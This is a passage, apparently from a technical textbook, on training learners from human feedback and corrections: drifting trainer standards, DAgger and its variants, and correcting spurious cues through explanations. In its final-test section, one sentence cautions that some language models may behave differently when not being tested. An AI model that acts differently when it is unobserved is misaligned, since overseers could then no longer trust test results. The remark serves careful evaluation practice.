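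Their explanation is that people work to improve whatever number they can see. Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, which probably taught the agent little. Trainers in this group who concentrated their feedback had better agents. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analyzed the same experiment at greater length in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They simulated trainers who were distracted by the chart and found that this could account for the poor results. The simulation makes the explanation plausible but can't establish what the real trainers were thinking.

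Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which more feedback was not more useful. The agent was designed to choose worse actions whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers responded with more feedback, but their agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

### Recent evidence of drift

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that trainers reward a learner for trying things at first and later expect it to reach the goal. To test this, the researchers used an image-recognition network to place similar stretches of behaviour near each other on a map, then coloured each by its score. In two games, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, similar behaviour had received very different scores. The pattern was less clear in Bowling, the game that the Deep TAMER trainers taught, so those trainers' success may be weak evidence about tasks in which trainers' standards drift more.

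Late or careless scoring would also scatter the colours, so the map alone doesn't prove that standards changed. Whatever the cause, *Pref-GUIDE* learns from preferences instead of fitting a model directly to the scores. Comparing two behaviours can cancel out a moving standard if the trainer scored both at about the same time. The routes worth 8 and 5 differ by (8 − V) − (5 − V), or 3, whatever the policy's average value V is.

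*CueLearner* (2025) makes the standard for feedback explicit by having the trainer give feedback relative to the action a base policy proposes. This feedback covers only the situations and actions that the policy produces, so the method can collect new feedback as it refines the policy.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that an advantage represents this kind of feedback better than a reward does. It relies on MacGlashan and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it leaves open whether other signals behave the same way.

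Old feedback can lose its value even if the trainer's standard never changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tracked a language-model agent's mistakes early, midway and late in training, and found that the common types of failure changed in all four test environments. The experiment used AI-written diagnoses rather than human trainers, but it suggests that a trainer's early scores may cover mistakes the learner no longer makes and miss its newer ones.

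### Checking how a trainer judges

Designers can detect drift by recording several actions early in training and showing them again later, mixed with new ones. If the trainer now scores the old actions lower, their standard has risen. One repeat isn't enough, because scores for the same step in the dog experiment had standard deviations of more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Designers can also repeat some actions within a few minutes, before the learner has changed much, to see how much the trainer's scores vary without drift.

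Designers should also record how often the trainer gives feedback and how well the learner performs. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, notes that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. If feedback fades as performance rises, the designer can have the learner repeat an old mistake, where this is safe. A trainer who punishes it promptly is still paying attention and has probably stopped praising what they now take for granted. A trainer who doesn't respond may be tired or may not have noticed.

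Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded good actions, others mostly punished bad ones, and some hardly responded at all. Silence suggests a mistake when it comes from a trainer who mostly rewards, but approval when it comes from one who mostly punishes. In another study they describe, changing the instructions changed what trainers meant by silence. The learner should therefore treat silence as no information unless the trainer has agreed to use it in a particular way.

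These checks can guide the choice of algorithm. TAMER suits trainers who give an action the same score whenever they see it. If scores for the same action fall as the learner improves, COACH or comparisons between recent behaviours are better choices. A designer who has to use TAMER can ask trainers to judge against a fixed standard, with recorded examples of poor, acceptable and good behaviour on screen, and then repeat the old actions to check that trainers still apply that standard.

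## Collecting corrections in the situations the learner creates

A trainer who scores a learner's actions judges them in the situations the learner reaches, whereas demonstrations show only the situations an expert reaches, and the learner may not stay in those. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a human driver. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the car can predict the driver's actions very well by repeating the previous action. This rule does well on held-out data (recordings kept out of training to test the model), because the previous action there is always the human's. On the road, the previous action is the car's own, so if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

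Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. The learner causes this shift, because each of its actions affects the situations it meets next. The problem is typical of behaviour cloning, which trains a learner to copy an expert's recorded actions. More recordings may not help, because an expert who never makes the learner's mistakes never demonstrates how to recover from them.

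### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a worst-case bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the task's length:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T is the number of steps in a run, and J is the expected total cost of the run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches. The learner's error rate on held-out demonstrations is an estimate of ε.

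Suppose a robot has an error rate of 1% and a run lasts 100 steps. If the robot recovers from every error at once, it takes one wrong step per run on average. If it never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is wrong. The chance that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 wrong steps per run.

| Steps in a run | Wrong steps if every error is recovered at once | Wrong steps if the first error is never recovered from | Bound, T²ε |
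|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

When the robot can't recover, doubling a short run from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. The growth slows in long runs because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total number of steps. For the same reason, the bound gives no useful information here from 100 steps onwards.

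Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a different bound for a learner whose error rate is known in the situations it reaches itself:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake never sets the expert back more than five steps, u is 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 5 to the cost. If one mistake can send a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and this bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

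The two bounds also use ε for different error rates, the first for errors on the expert's path and the second for errors in the situations the learner creates. A robot that errs 1% of the time on the expert's path might err 10% of the time in the situations it creates, because recovering can be harder than doing the task properly. With u equal to 1, the second bound would then allow ten wrong steps instead of one. Interactive training therefore has the better guarantee only if the learner can achieve a low error rate in those situations.

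### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the learner in those situations:

1. The expert performs the task while software records each situation and the expert's action.
2. The learner trains a policy on all the records so far.
3. The learner runs this policy, and the software records the situations it reaches. In some versions, the expert's action replaces the learner's at random steps, less often in each round.
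4. The expert labels every recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
5. The software adds these labels to the earlier records, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The learner's actions determine which situations enter the dataset, but it learns to copy the expert's actions. Keeping the old records stops the learner from training only on its latest mistakes.

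Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. With behaviour cloning, extra laps didn't reduce falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

Another test of DAgger used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the results of its actions. The program always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger collected labels in those positions, which taught the learner to get unstuck.

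DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with u times T. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning the training error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Some linear models satisfy this assumption, but deep neural networks generally don't. Even when the loss is strongly convex, the guarantee is limited by the lowest error rate any single policy available to the learner can achieve on all the collected data.

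### On-policy data and sight of the policy

Data from situations that the learner's current policy reaches, called on-policy data, help even if the labeller never sees that policy act. Nobody had to watch Mario play for the planning program's labels to work. A person could also label still images in random order, without knowing which mistake led to which image, and the learner would still train on the situations it meets in use.

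Seeing what the policy does also lets the trainer choose where to intervene. In Sena and Howard's plant experiment, trainers who watched rollouts from points across the tray gave fewer demonstrations that added little. They still demonstrated by guiding the arm themselves, so the data weren't on-policy.

| | Trainer doesn't see the policy act | Trainer sees the policy act |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the expert's situations | Offline demonstration | Demonstration with rollouts in between |
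| Data from the learner's situations | Labels for shuffled images from rollouts | Takeover during a rollout |

Suppose the sorting robot, which puts every block in the nearest bin, puts a cube in the ball bin. An expert who always sorts correctly never shows how to take the cube out, but on-policy labels do. However, on-policy data only cover situations the robot reaches from the starting positions used in training. If every run starts with the blocks in front of their matching bins, the robot makes no mistakes and the data contain no sign of its wrong rule. A trainer who can see the robot's behaviour can expose the rule by starting the blocks elsewhere, if they think to do so.

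### Letting the trainer take over

DAgger is awkward for people because they have to choose actions without being in control. A person driving a car normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the learner is driving, the person's steering has no effect. If control switches at random between the person and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and the person may overcorrect.

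*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to switch control (HG stands for "human-gated"). The learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. The software records the person's actions only while they are driving, then retrains the learner on all the data.

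Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with behaviour cloning and DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars. All three learners started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than the other methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the steering had made the person's labels worse, but they didn't test this separately. At every time step, their version of DAgger randomly chose whether the person or the learner was in control. The person's share fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the fifth. Giving the learner full control would have removed the switching, but the car would then not have responded to the person's steering.

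They repeated the comparison on a real car with simulated obstacles:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving for firm statistical conclusions. DAgger and HG-DAgger differed by only one collision and one departure, which could easily be due to chance.

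Trainers take over when they judge the situation dangerous, so their takeovers can also be used to set a warning level for the learner's uncertainty, which a designer would otherwise have to guess. Kelly and colleagues trained a group of neural networks and measured "doubt" by how much their outputs varied. They recorded the doubt whenever the person took over, then averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when doubt at the start was below the threshold and 7.5 when it was above. Road departures rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per kilometre.

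### When on-policy labels make things worse

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether on-policy labels from real people improve a robot. Human-centric sampling collects data while a person controls the robot. Robot-centric sampling, as in DAgger, collects a person's labels for situations the robot has reached. Ten students familiar with robotics taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster.

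Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For human-centric training, they gave 40 more. For robot-centric training, they watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's runs and used a mouse to show how it should have moved. The order of the two conditions varied between students. Robots succeeded in about 60% of tests after human-centric training and about 40% after robot-centric training.

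Five of the students then drove the robot and tried to reproduce their own controls through the labelling screen. The correlation between their driving and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for movement in and out, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who knew how to drive the robot with a controller often couldn't show it with a mouse. The robot-centric data also included many situations that needed complicated recoveries, and the policies fitted those data less well.

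In this comparison, students in the robot-centric condition watched 40 of the robot's attempts, and their robots still did worse. This suggests that seeing the policy act isn't enough to make people teach better. It doesn't show that on-policy situations are harmful in themselves, because the conditions differed in how people gave their answers as well as in where the situations came from.

Laskey and colleagues ran simulations with a perfect expert, to remove the difficulty that human teachers have. In 100 generated grid worlds, a learner had to reach a goal and avoid penalties. Robot-centric training did better than human-centric training with a simple linear model, which couldn't represent the expert's policy. The two methods did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent it. This remained true when 30% of the labels were random, although both methods then needed more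 data.

They also proved that robot-centric training can fail permanently. In their example, a route has three forks, and the learner can only go left every time or right every time. Going left is better, but one time in four, a run that should go left slips to the right at the first fork, and the correct choice is then to go right twice.

If the learner's only demonstration is one of these unlucky runs, its labels are left, right, right, so the learner chooses "always right". Every later run then takes the wrong branch, where the expert's correct labels are again left, right, right, so more data never change the majority. Under behaviour cloning, most further demonstrations are left, left, left, and the learner eventually chooses correctly. A real learner has more than two policies, but the example shows how correct labels from irrelevant situations can keep a limited learner from improving.

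### Disturbing the demonstrator

A trainer can also demonstrate recoveries without running the learner's policy. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds small random disturbances to the robot's movements while a person controls it. The person corrects each disturbance, and the learner trains on the corrections.

Disturbances should resemble the errors that the learner will make in use. After each batch of demonstrations, DART compares the learner's proposed actions with the person's intended actions and bases the next disturbances on the differences. If the learner's steering typically differs from the person's by 2 degrees, the disturbances will also be about 2 degrees. The designer can then scale them up or down to match the error expected after training. When there are several controls, the disturbances also reproduce how errors in those controls occur together.

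In a simulated humanoid walking task, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during training, whereas the policies that DAgger ran while collecting data earned 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to reach objects in clutter, and DART improved performance by an average of 62% over behaviour cloning. Because only four people took part, that average is a rough guide to what others would achieve.

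DART brings the training data closer to the situations the learner creates without showing the trainer what the learner would do. The trainer feels disturbances that resemble the learner's errors, but can't use them to judge whether the learner is ready. The method also assumes that people keep aiming for the same actions despite the noise, and someone who tenses up or slows down may not.

### When interaction is worth the effort

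Behaviour cloning sometimes works well, which seems to conflict with its worst-case bound. Spencer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three regimes of covariate shift:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every situation the learner will reach? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough demonstrations |
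| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a good simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who can answer during training |

In the middle regime, the bound depends on C, the highest ratio of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert does. The extra loss from behaviour cloning is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. If C is 5 and u is 1, the limit in the 100-step example falls from 100 extra wrong steps to 5. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it visits, then using this information to correct training on the original demonstrations, without asking the expert for more answers.

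They conjecture that many real tasks fall into this regime. They found that common imitation-learning benchmarks belong to the easy regime, where behaviour cloning does very well, so a method's success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that it can handle compounding errors.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found that interaction can help even when the learner can represent the expert exactly. They start from an earlier result that, in general, no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning when methods are compared by the number of complete runs the expert labels. That result is consistent with the T² bound because it describes how performance improves with more demonstrations from an expert the learner can copy perfectly, while the bound limits the damage that a given error rate can do.

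Counting individual labels changes the comparison. In Li and Zhang's method, the learner completes a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen situation from it, and the learner updates before the next run. This has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning if

cost ratio < R / μ

by a comfortable margin. The cost ratio is the price of one interactive label divided by the price of one recorded action in a demonstration. R is the most reward a run can earn, and μ is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts afterwards. If R is 1,000 and μ is 10, interaction has the better guarantee as long as its labels cost well under 100 times as much. If one mistake can lose the whole reward, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

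Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated movement tasks with runs of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones. The experts were neural networks, which can label an isolated situation as easily as any other. A person may need to see what led up to it, and the students' trouble with the labelling screen suggests that the cost ratio can be high for people. The label count also omits the time needed to run the learner, which is considerable if each 1,000-step run produces one label.

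Most projects already have some demonstrations. Li and Zhang therefore propose a hybrid method that keeps only the policies consistent with those demonstrations and then asks for individual labels. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone. The hybrid did better than either alone in some of their tasks and at some label costs.

### A learner that states its plan

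A learner can ask for help so that the trainer doesn't have to watch every step. Most methods that do this hand over control when the learner is uncertain and discard the action it was considering. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot instead displays that action, for example by marking on an image where it plans to pick up an object and where it will put it.

If the trainer approves the plan, the robot carries it out and adds it to its demonstrations. If the plan is wrong, the trainer gives the correct action. They can also relabel the wrong plan as a demonstration of a different command. For example, if the command was "pick up the red block" and the robot planned to pick up the blue one, the plan becomes a correct example for "pick up the blue block".

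The robot asks whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and it asks about some other plans at random to catch mistakes it is confident about. The designer can set the threshold by sensitivity, the share of wrong plans that the trainer gets to see:

total sensitivity = s + p(1 − s)

Here s is the share of wrong plans that the threshold catches, and p is the probability of a random question. In their main simulations, Luijkx and colleagues set p at 0.2 and aimed to catch 90% of wrong plans in total. The threshold then has to catch 87.5% of the wrong plans, and random questions catch a fifth of the rest. On average, the robot still carries out 10 of every 100 wrong plans without asking.

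The researchers trained ten agents in each setting on simulated tasks such as packing objects and putting blocks in bowls, and each agent collected 300 demonstrations. ASkDAgger did as well as or better than a version that used only the trainer's actions, and it needed fewer of those actions because approved and relabelled plans also counted as demonstrations. It did clearly better with objects that the training commands had never named. Some of these objects had been present as distractors, so the robot had sometimes planned to pick them up by mistake and received a new label for the plan.

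This method collects on-policy data and shows trainers what the policy plans to do before it acts. It suits decisions that a person has time to review, such as where to grasp an object, but not steering corrections made several times a second. Trainers also have to check plans carefully, because the robot will learn from any bad plan they approve.

### What takeovers remove from the data

Because a takeover ends a run early, it also leaves gaps in the training data. Suppose a driver always takes the wheel when the car is 50 centimetres from the edge of the road. The data then contain many recoveries from 50 centimetres and none from 20. If the car gets that close when it later drives itself, it has no example of how to recover.

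Even rare interventions can change most runs. If an expert acts at random on 1% of steps, 63% of runs with 100 steps include at least one expert action. In Ross and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the difference between assisted and unassisted runs is informative only when the expert takes less than 1/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in a run. That threshold is 1% here. Human experts tend to take over just as the learner gets into trouble, rather than at random, so the assisted runs leave out the failures that matter most.

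ASkDAgger has a similar gap. When the trainer corrects a bad plan, the robot continues from the result of the correction, so the data don't include what would have followed the bad plan.

Letting the learner continue would fill these gaps, but an unfinished policy can injure people or damage equipment. HG-DAgger relies on the trainer to prevent this. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. Their tests on the real car used a safety driver as well as the trainer.

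### A procedure and a final test

The trainer can collect corrections in stages, with less help as the learner improves.

1. **Start with demonstrations.** They should cover the starting positions that the learner will meet in use. An untrained policy mostly reaches situations that won't matter later, so on-policy data are of little use at first. If small disturbances are safe, the trainer should include some recoveries.

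2. **Run the learner where mistakes are cheap.** This may be in simulation, at low speed or with soft objects. If no such setting exists, use disturbed demonstrations instead of the learner's own runs.

3. **Ask for corrections that people can give accurately.** For continuous movement, let the trainer take over and keep control until the recovery is complete. For slower decisions, show the plan and let the trainer approve or correct it. Before using a labelling screen, ask trainers to reproduce their own controls on it, as Laskey and colleagues did.

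4. **Let harmless mistakes continue for a while.** The trainer can then demonstrate recoveries from further away. Record the learner's situation and intended action at every takeover, so that later tests can start there.

5. **Retrain on all the data and repeat.** Continue until takeovers become rare. This isn't proof that the learner is ready, because a tired or overconfident trainer also takes over less often.

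6. **Test the finished policy without interventions.** Stop training first, and choose starting positions that span the task, as with the test grid for the plant tray. The trainer may stop a run to prevent harm, but must count it as a failure. The results apply to later use only if the learner behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which isn't certain for some language models.

Each test run should last as long as a run in actual use. A robot with a 1% chance of error at each step gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. The test should also include enough runs to reveal occasional failures. A robot that fails one full-length run in 20 has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 independent runs in a row. If the robot fails during the test, the trainer can collect corrections from that point before testing it on a new set of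 runs.

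## Inspecting and correcting the learner's reasons

A learner can pass a long final test for the wrong reason if the test contains the same false cue as the training data. A false cue, or spurious correlation, is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by marks that differed between hospitals. Models like these do well on held-out images from the same source, but their accuracy can drop sharply on images from elsewhere.

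A trainer who sees only predictions needs a case where the cue and the right answer don't occur together, such as a horse without a tag, to catch such a model. If the trainer could also see the model's reasons, they could catch it even on a horse that it classifies correctly.

### Local explanations and readable models

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the logic of the whole model.

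LIME is a widely used method for local explanations. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by hiding some words of a document or some patches of a photo, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these predictions, giving more importance to copies close to the original. A large positive weight on a patch means the patch pushed the model towards its answer. Other methods calculate a gradient, which is how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly.

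Both kinds of method produce a map of the parts that mattered, but the map doesn't show how the model used them. If it highlights a red cube, the model may have responded to the shape or the colour.

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a table of feature weights, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. Even then, finding a mistake is easier than fixing it. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* reports that people's corrections made the robot's programs more complete, but correctness rose by only 6.87% on average, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

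A concept bottleneck model is a compromise between a readable model and a neural network. One part estimates concepts that people have named, such as "has flat faces" or "has a curved surface" for a photo of a block, and another part computes the answer from those estimates alone. The trainer can intervene by replacing an estimate with the true value. Suppose the model classifies a cube as a ball and gives "has flat faces" a probability of only 0.2. If setting this to 1 changes the answer to "cube", the error was in recognising the concept. If all the concepts are correct and the answer is still wrong, either the model combines them incorrectly or the list of concepts is incomplete.

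An intervention corrects one answer but doesn't retrain the model. The named concepts can also hide a false cue. For example, the model might estimate "has flat faces" from the colour of the table.

### Explanatory interactive learning

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combined local explanations with a learner that asks questions. They call this explanatory interactive learning, and it works in a loop:

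1. The learner picks an unlabelled case, usually one about which it is uncertain.
2. It displays its prediction and a local explanation.
3. The trainer checks both and corrects the label, the explanation or both.
4. The software converts the corrections into training data or constraints, and the learner retrains.
5. The loop repeats until the trainer runs out of time or the model is good enough.

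Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes:

| Prediction | Explanation | What the trainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Treated as wrong | Gives the correct label |
| Right | Wrong | Marks the parts that should not have mattered |

Ordinary labelling cannot correct the last of these, because the label is already right. The treatment of wrong predictions is simplified, since a map can highlight exactly the right part of a photo even when the prediction is wrong. Marking that part as irrelevant would then do harm.

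### Turning a correction into training

Suppose the sorting robot recognises blocks from photos, and the trainer photographed every cube on a blue mat and every ball on a grey one. To keep the arithmetic short, let the classifier use only two numbers. Shape, s, is +1 for a cube and −1 for a ball. Background, b, is +1 for blue and −1 for grey. The classifier has learned

score = s + 2b

P(cube) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

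A cube on the blue mat has a score of 3, so the classifier gives "cube" a probability of 0.95. The answer is right, but two-thirds of the score comes from the mat. The same cube on the grey mat has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the robot would treat it as a ball.

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, corrects this with counterexamples. The trainer marks the mat as irrelevant, and the software copies the photo, changes the mat to grey and keeps the label "cube". The classifier mislabels the copy, so retraining increases the weight on shape relative to the mat. If the software adds a copy with the other mat for every photo, each mat appears equally often with each shape and no longer helps predict the label. A single copy among hundreds of uncorrected photos would have much less effect.

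The number of copies grows with the number of corrections. If the trainer marks three parts of an image and the software makes five copies for each, one correction adds 15 examples. The method works with any kind of model, but the software must be able to change the marked part without changing the right answer. This is easy when the part is a mat, but much harder when it is the look that a particular hospital's scanner gives an X-ray.

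The alternative is to penalise the model for relying on the marked parts. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, use a version of the "right for the right reasons" loss, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017. In simplified form, the loss for one example is

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × g)² + weight penalty

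The sum runs over the inputs. A is 1 for an input the trainer has marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient g measures how much a small change in an input would change the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes. λ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers, and the last term penalizes large weights.

For the mat, g is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.953), or −1.81, and its square is 3.28. A classifier that uses only shape, with a score of 3s, also gives the photographed cube a probability of 0.95. Both classifiers have a prediction error of 0.049, so the label gives no basis for choosing between them. Schramowski and colleagues pass on the advice to choose λ so that the answers and the reasons contribute about equally. With λ at 0.015 and the weight penalty left out, the loss is 0.098 for the classifier that uses the mat and 0.049 for the one that uses shape, so training favours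 shape.

This loss needs no altered photos, but it works only with models that have gradients. It also limits the effect of small changes to the input, and swapping a mat is a large change. With two classes, the penalty vanishes wherever the model gives each class a probability of 50%, however much the model relies on the background. Schramowski and colleagues apply the penalty to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which suits maps that highlight whole regions.

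*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that penalising a wrong reason doesn't necessarily teach the right one. If the lamp was also brighter over the blue mat, the classifier could switch from the mat to the lighting. The paper argues that marking what should matter is easier for trainers than listing every possible mistake, and that it is best to remove a known false cue from the data. The robot's trainers could crop out the mat or take new photos, which is simpler than either correction method. Corrections are more useful when new data are expensive or the cue is hard to cut out.

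### Experiments with planted and accidental cues

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A simple neural network trained without corrections scored 48% on the test pictures. It scored 82% with one counterexample per training picture and 85% with three or five. A network trained with the gradient penalty also scored 85%.

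A program supplied these corrections and marked the patch perfectly in every training picture. The experiment therefore shows that complete, accurate corrections can remove most of the effect of a simple cue. It gives no evidence about whether people would notice the patch or how many pictures they would need to correct.

In another test, two different rules gave the same answer for every picture, and the simulated trainer's corrections favoured one of them. The corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with a boundary), because it could satisfy them and still use both rules. They had a clear effect on a version designed to use few features. A trainer whose corrections seem to have no effect may therefore need to change the model rather than add more corrections.

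Schramowski and colleagues studied an accidental cue in images used to train neural networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. The images showed discs of leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some were ordinary colour photos and others were hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which made the researchers suspicious. Its maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots.

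A plant physiologist examined the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then penalised the network for using anything outside the leaf. They had no images without the cue, so they replaced the background in the test images with an average colour:

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
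| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

These figures give healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. With one of the replacement backgrounds, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The correction lowered accuracy by four points on the original images, where the agar had helped, and raised it by 32 points where the agar no longer helped. The corrected network still lost accuracy when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the altered images may have looked unlike anything in its training.

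The correction worked less well on the colour photos, where the network never fully ignored the background. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the photos containing less information about the disease. If signs of the disease are hard to detect, a network has little besides the background to base its predictions on.

The physiologist made one general decision and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction, so the study did not test a person correcting images one at a time. It does show what a subject expert can contribute, since knowing that a diagnosis can't be based on agar takes knowledge of biology rather than machine learning.

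In the same paper, the researchers corrected a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Afterwards the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The maps are weak evidence that the classifier stopped relying on the tag, because they were computed from gradients, which the corrective training had pushed towards zero at the tag. Horse photos with the tag removed would have been a better test.

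### Editing the words an email classifier uses

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball and let people directly correct its readable model. The model started with ten words as features. For each message, the program displayed the words that influenced the prediction, the effect of folder size and the model's confidence. Users could add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance and undo any change. They could immediately see which predictions had changed.

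The classifier estimates how likely each word is in each folder by counting:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words)

F is how often the word occurs in the labelled messages, and p is an extra count, normally 1. Dragging the bar changes p. Suppose the ten words occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and one of them occurs 4 times. Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 0.10. If the user raises that word's p from 1 to 7, the probability becomes (7 + 4)/(16 + 40), or 0.20. EluciDebug adjusts p as new labels arrive so that the labels don't outweigh the user's correction.

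Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. The model began with ten labelled messages, and 1,185 others were available. Forty participants had the full program, while the other 37 could only label messages.

| Measure | Labels only | Full program |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
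| Changes to words | None | 61 |
| F1 score with the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word as a feature | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

When the models used the selected words, people with the full program built better classifiers than people who only labelled messages, and each action improved the F1 score about twice as much. But when the researchers retrained the models with every word in the labelled messages, the people who only labelled had better classifiers. They had labelled nearly four times as many messages, and the larger models could use the extra labels. Three people with the full program labelled nothing. Seeing and editing the reasons was most useful when labels were scarce, and it may have distracted people from labelling, which was a simpler way to improve the model.

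The difference in understanding is harder to interpret. Kulesza and colleagues measured it by asking participants why a similar classifier would sort new messages as it did. Participants who had used the full program also had a display of that classifier's important words during the test, so part of their lead may come from reading the answers off the display. Most of the lead was on words with no obvious link to a topic, and the display would have shown those words. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well, though one had seen it explained beside every message.

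Across all participants, better understanding went with better classifiers, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.28).

### How explanations change trust

Teso and Kersting asked 17 students about a learner that classified tiny black-and-white images. An image was positive if both of its top corners were white. The students watched the same five rounds three times. The learner's predictions were identical each time, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, but the explanations differed:

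| What the students saw | Believed it classified correctly | Believed it had learned the right rule | Wanted to test ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Explanations that became correct | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Explanations that stayed wrong | 29% | 12% | 41% |

Wrong explanations made most students reject the model even though its last predictions were right. This is a sensible response to a wrong rule. But correct explanations persuaded almost two-thirds of the group, even though two correct predictions are weak evidence that the model has learned the right rule. The students answered questions about all three versions, so they could easily compare them and guess what the researchers were interested in.

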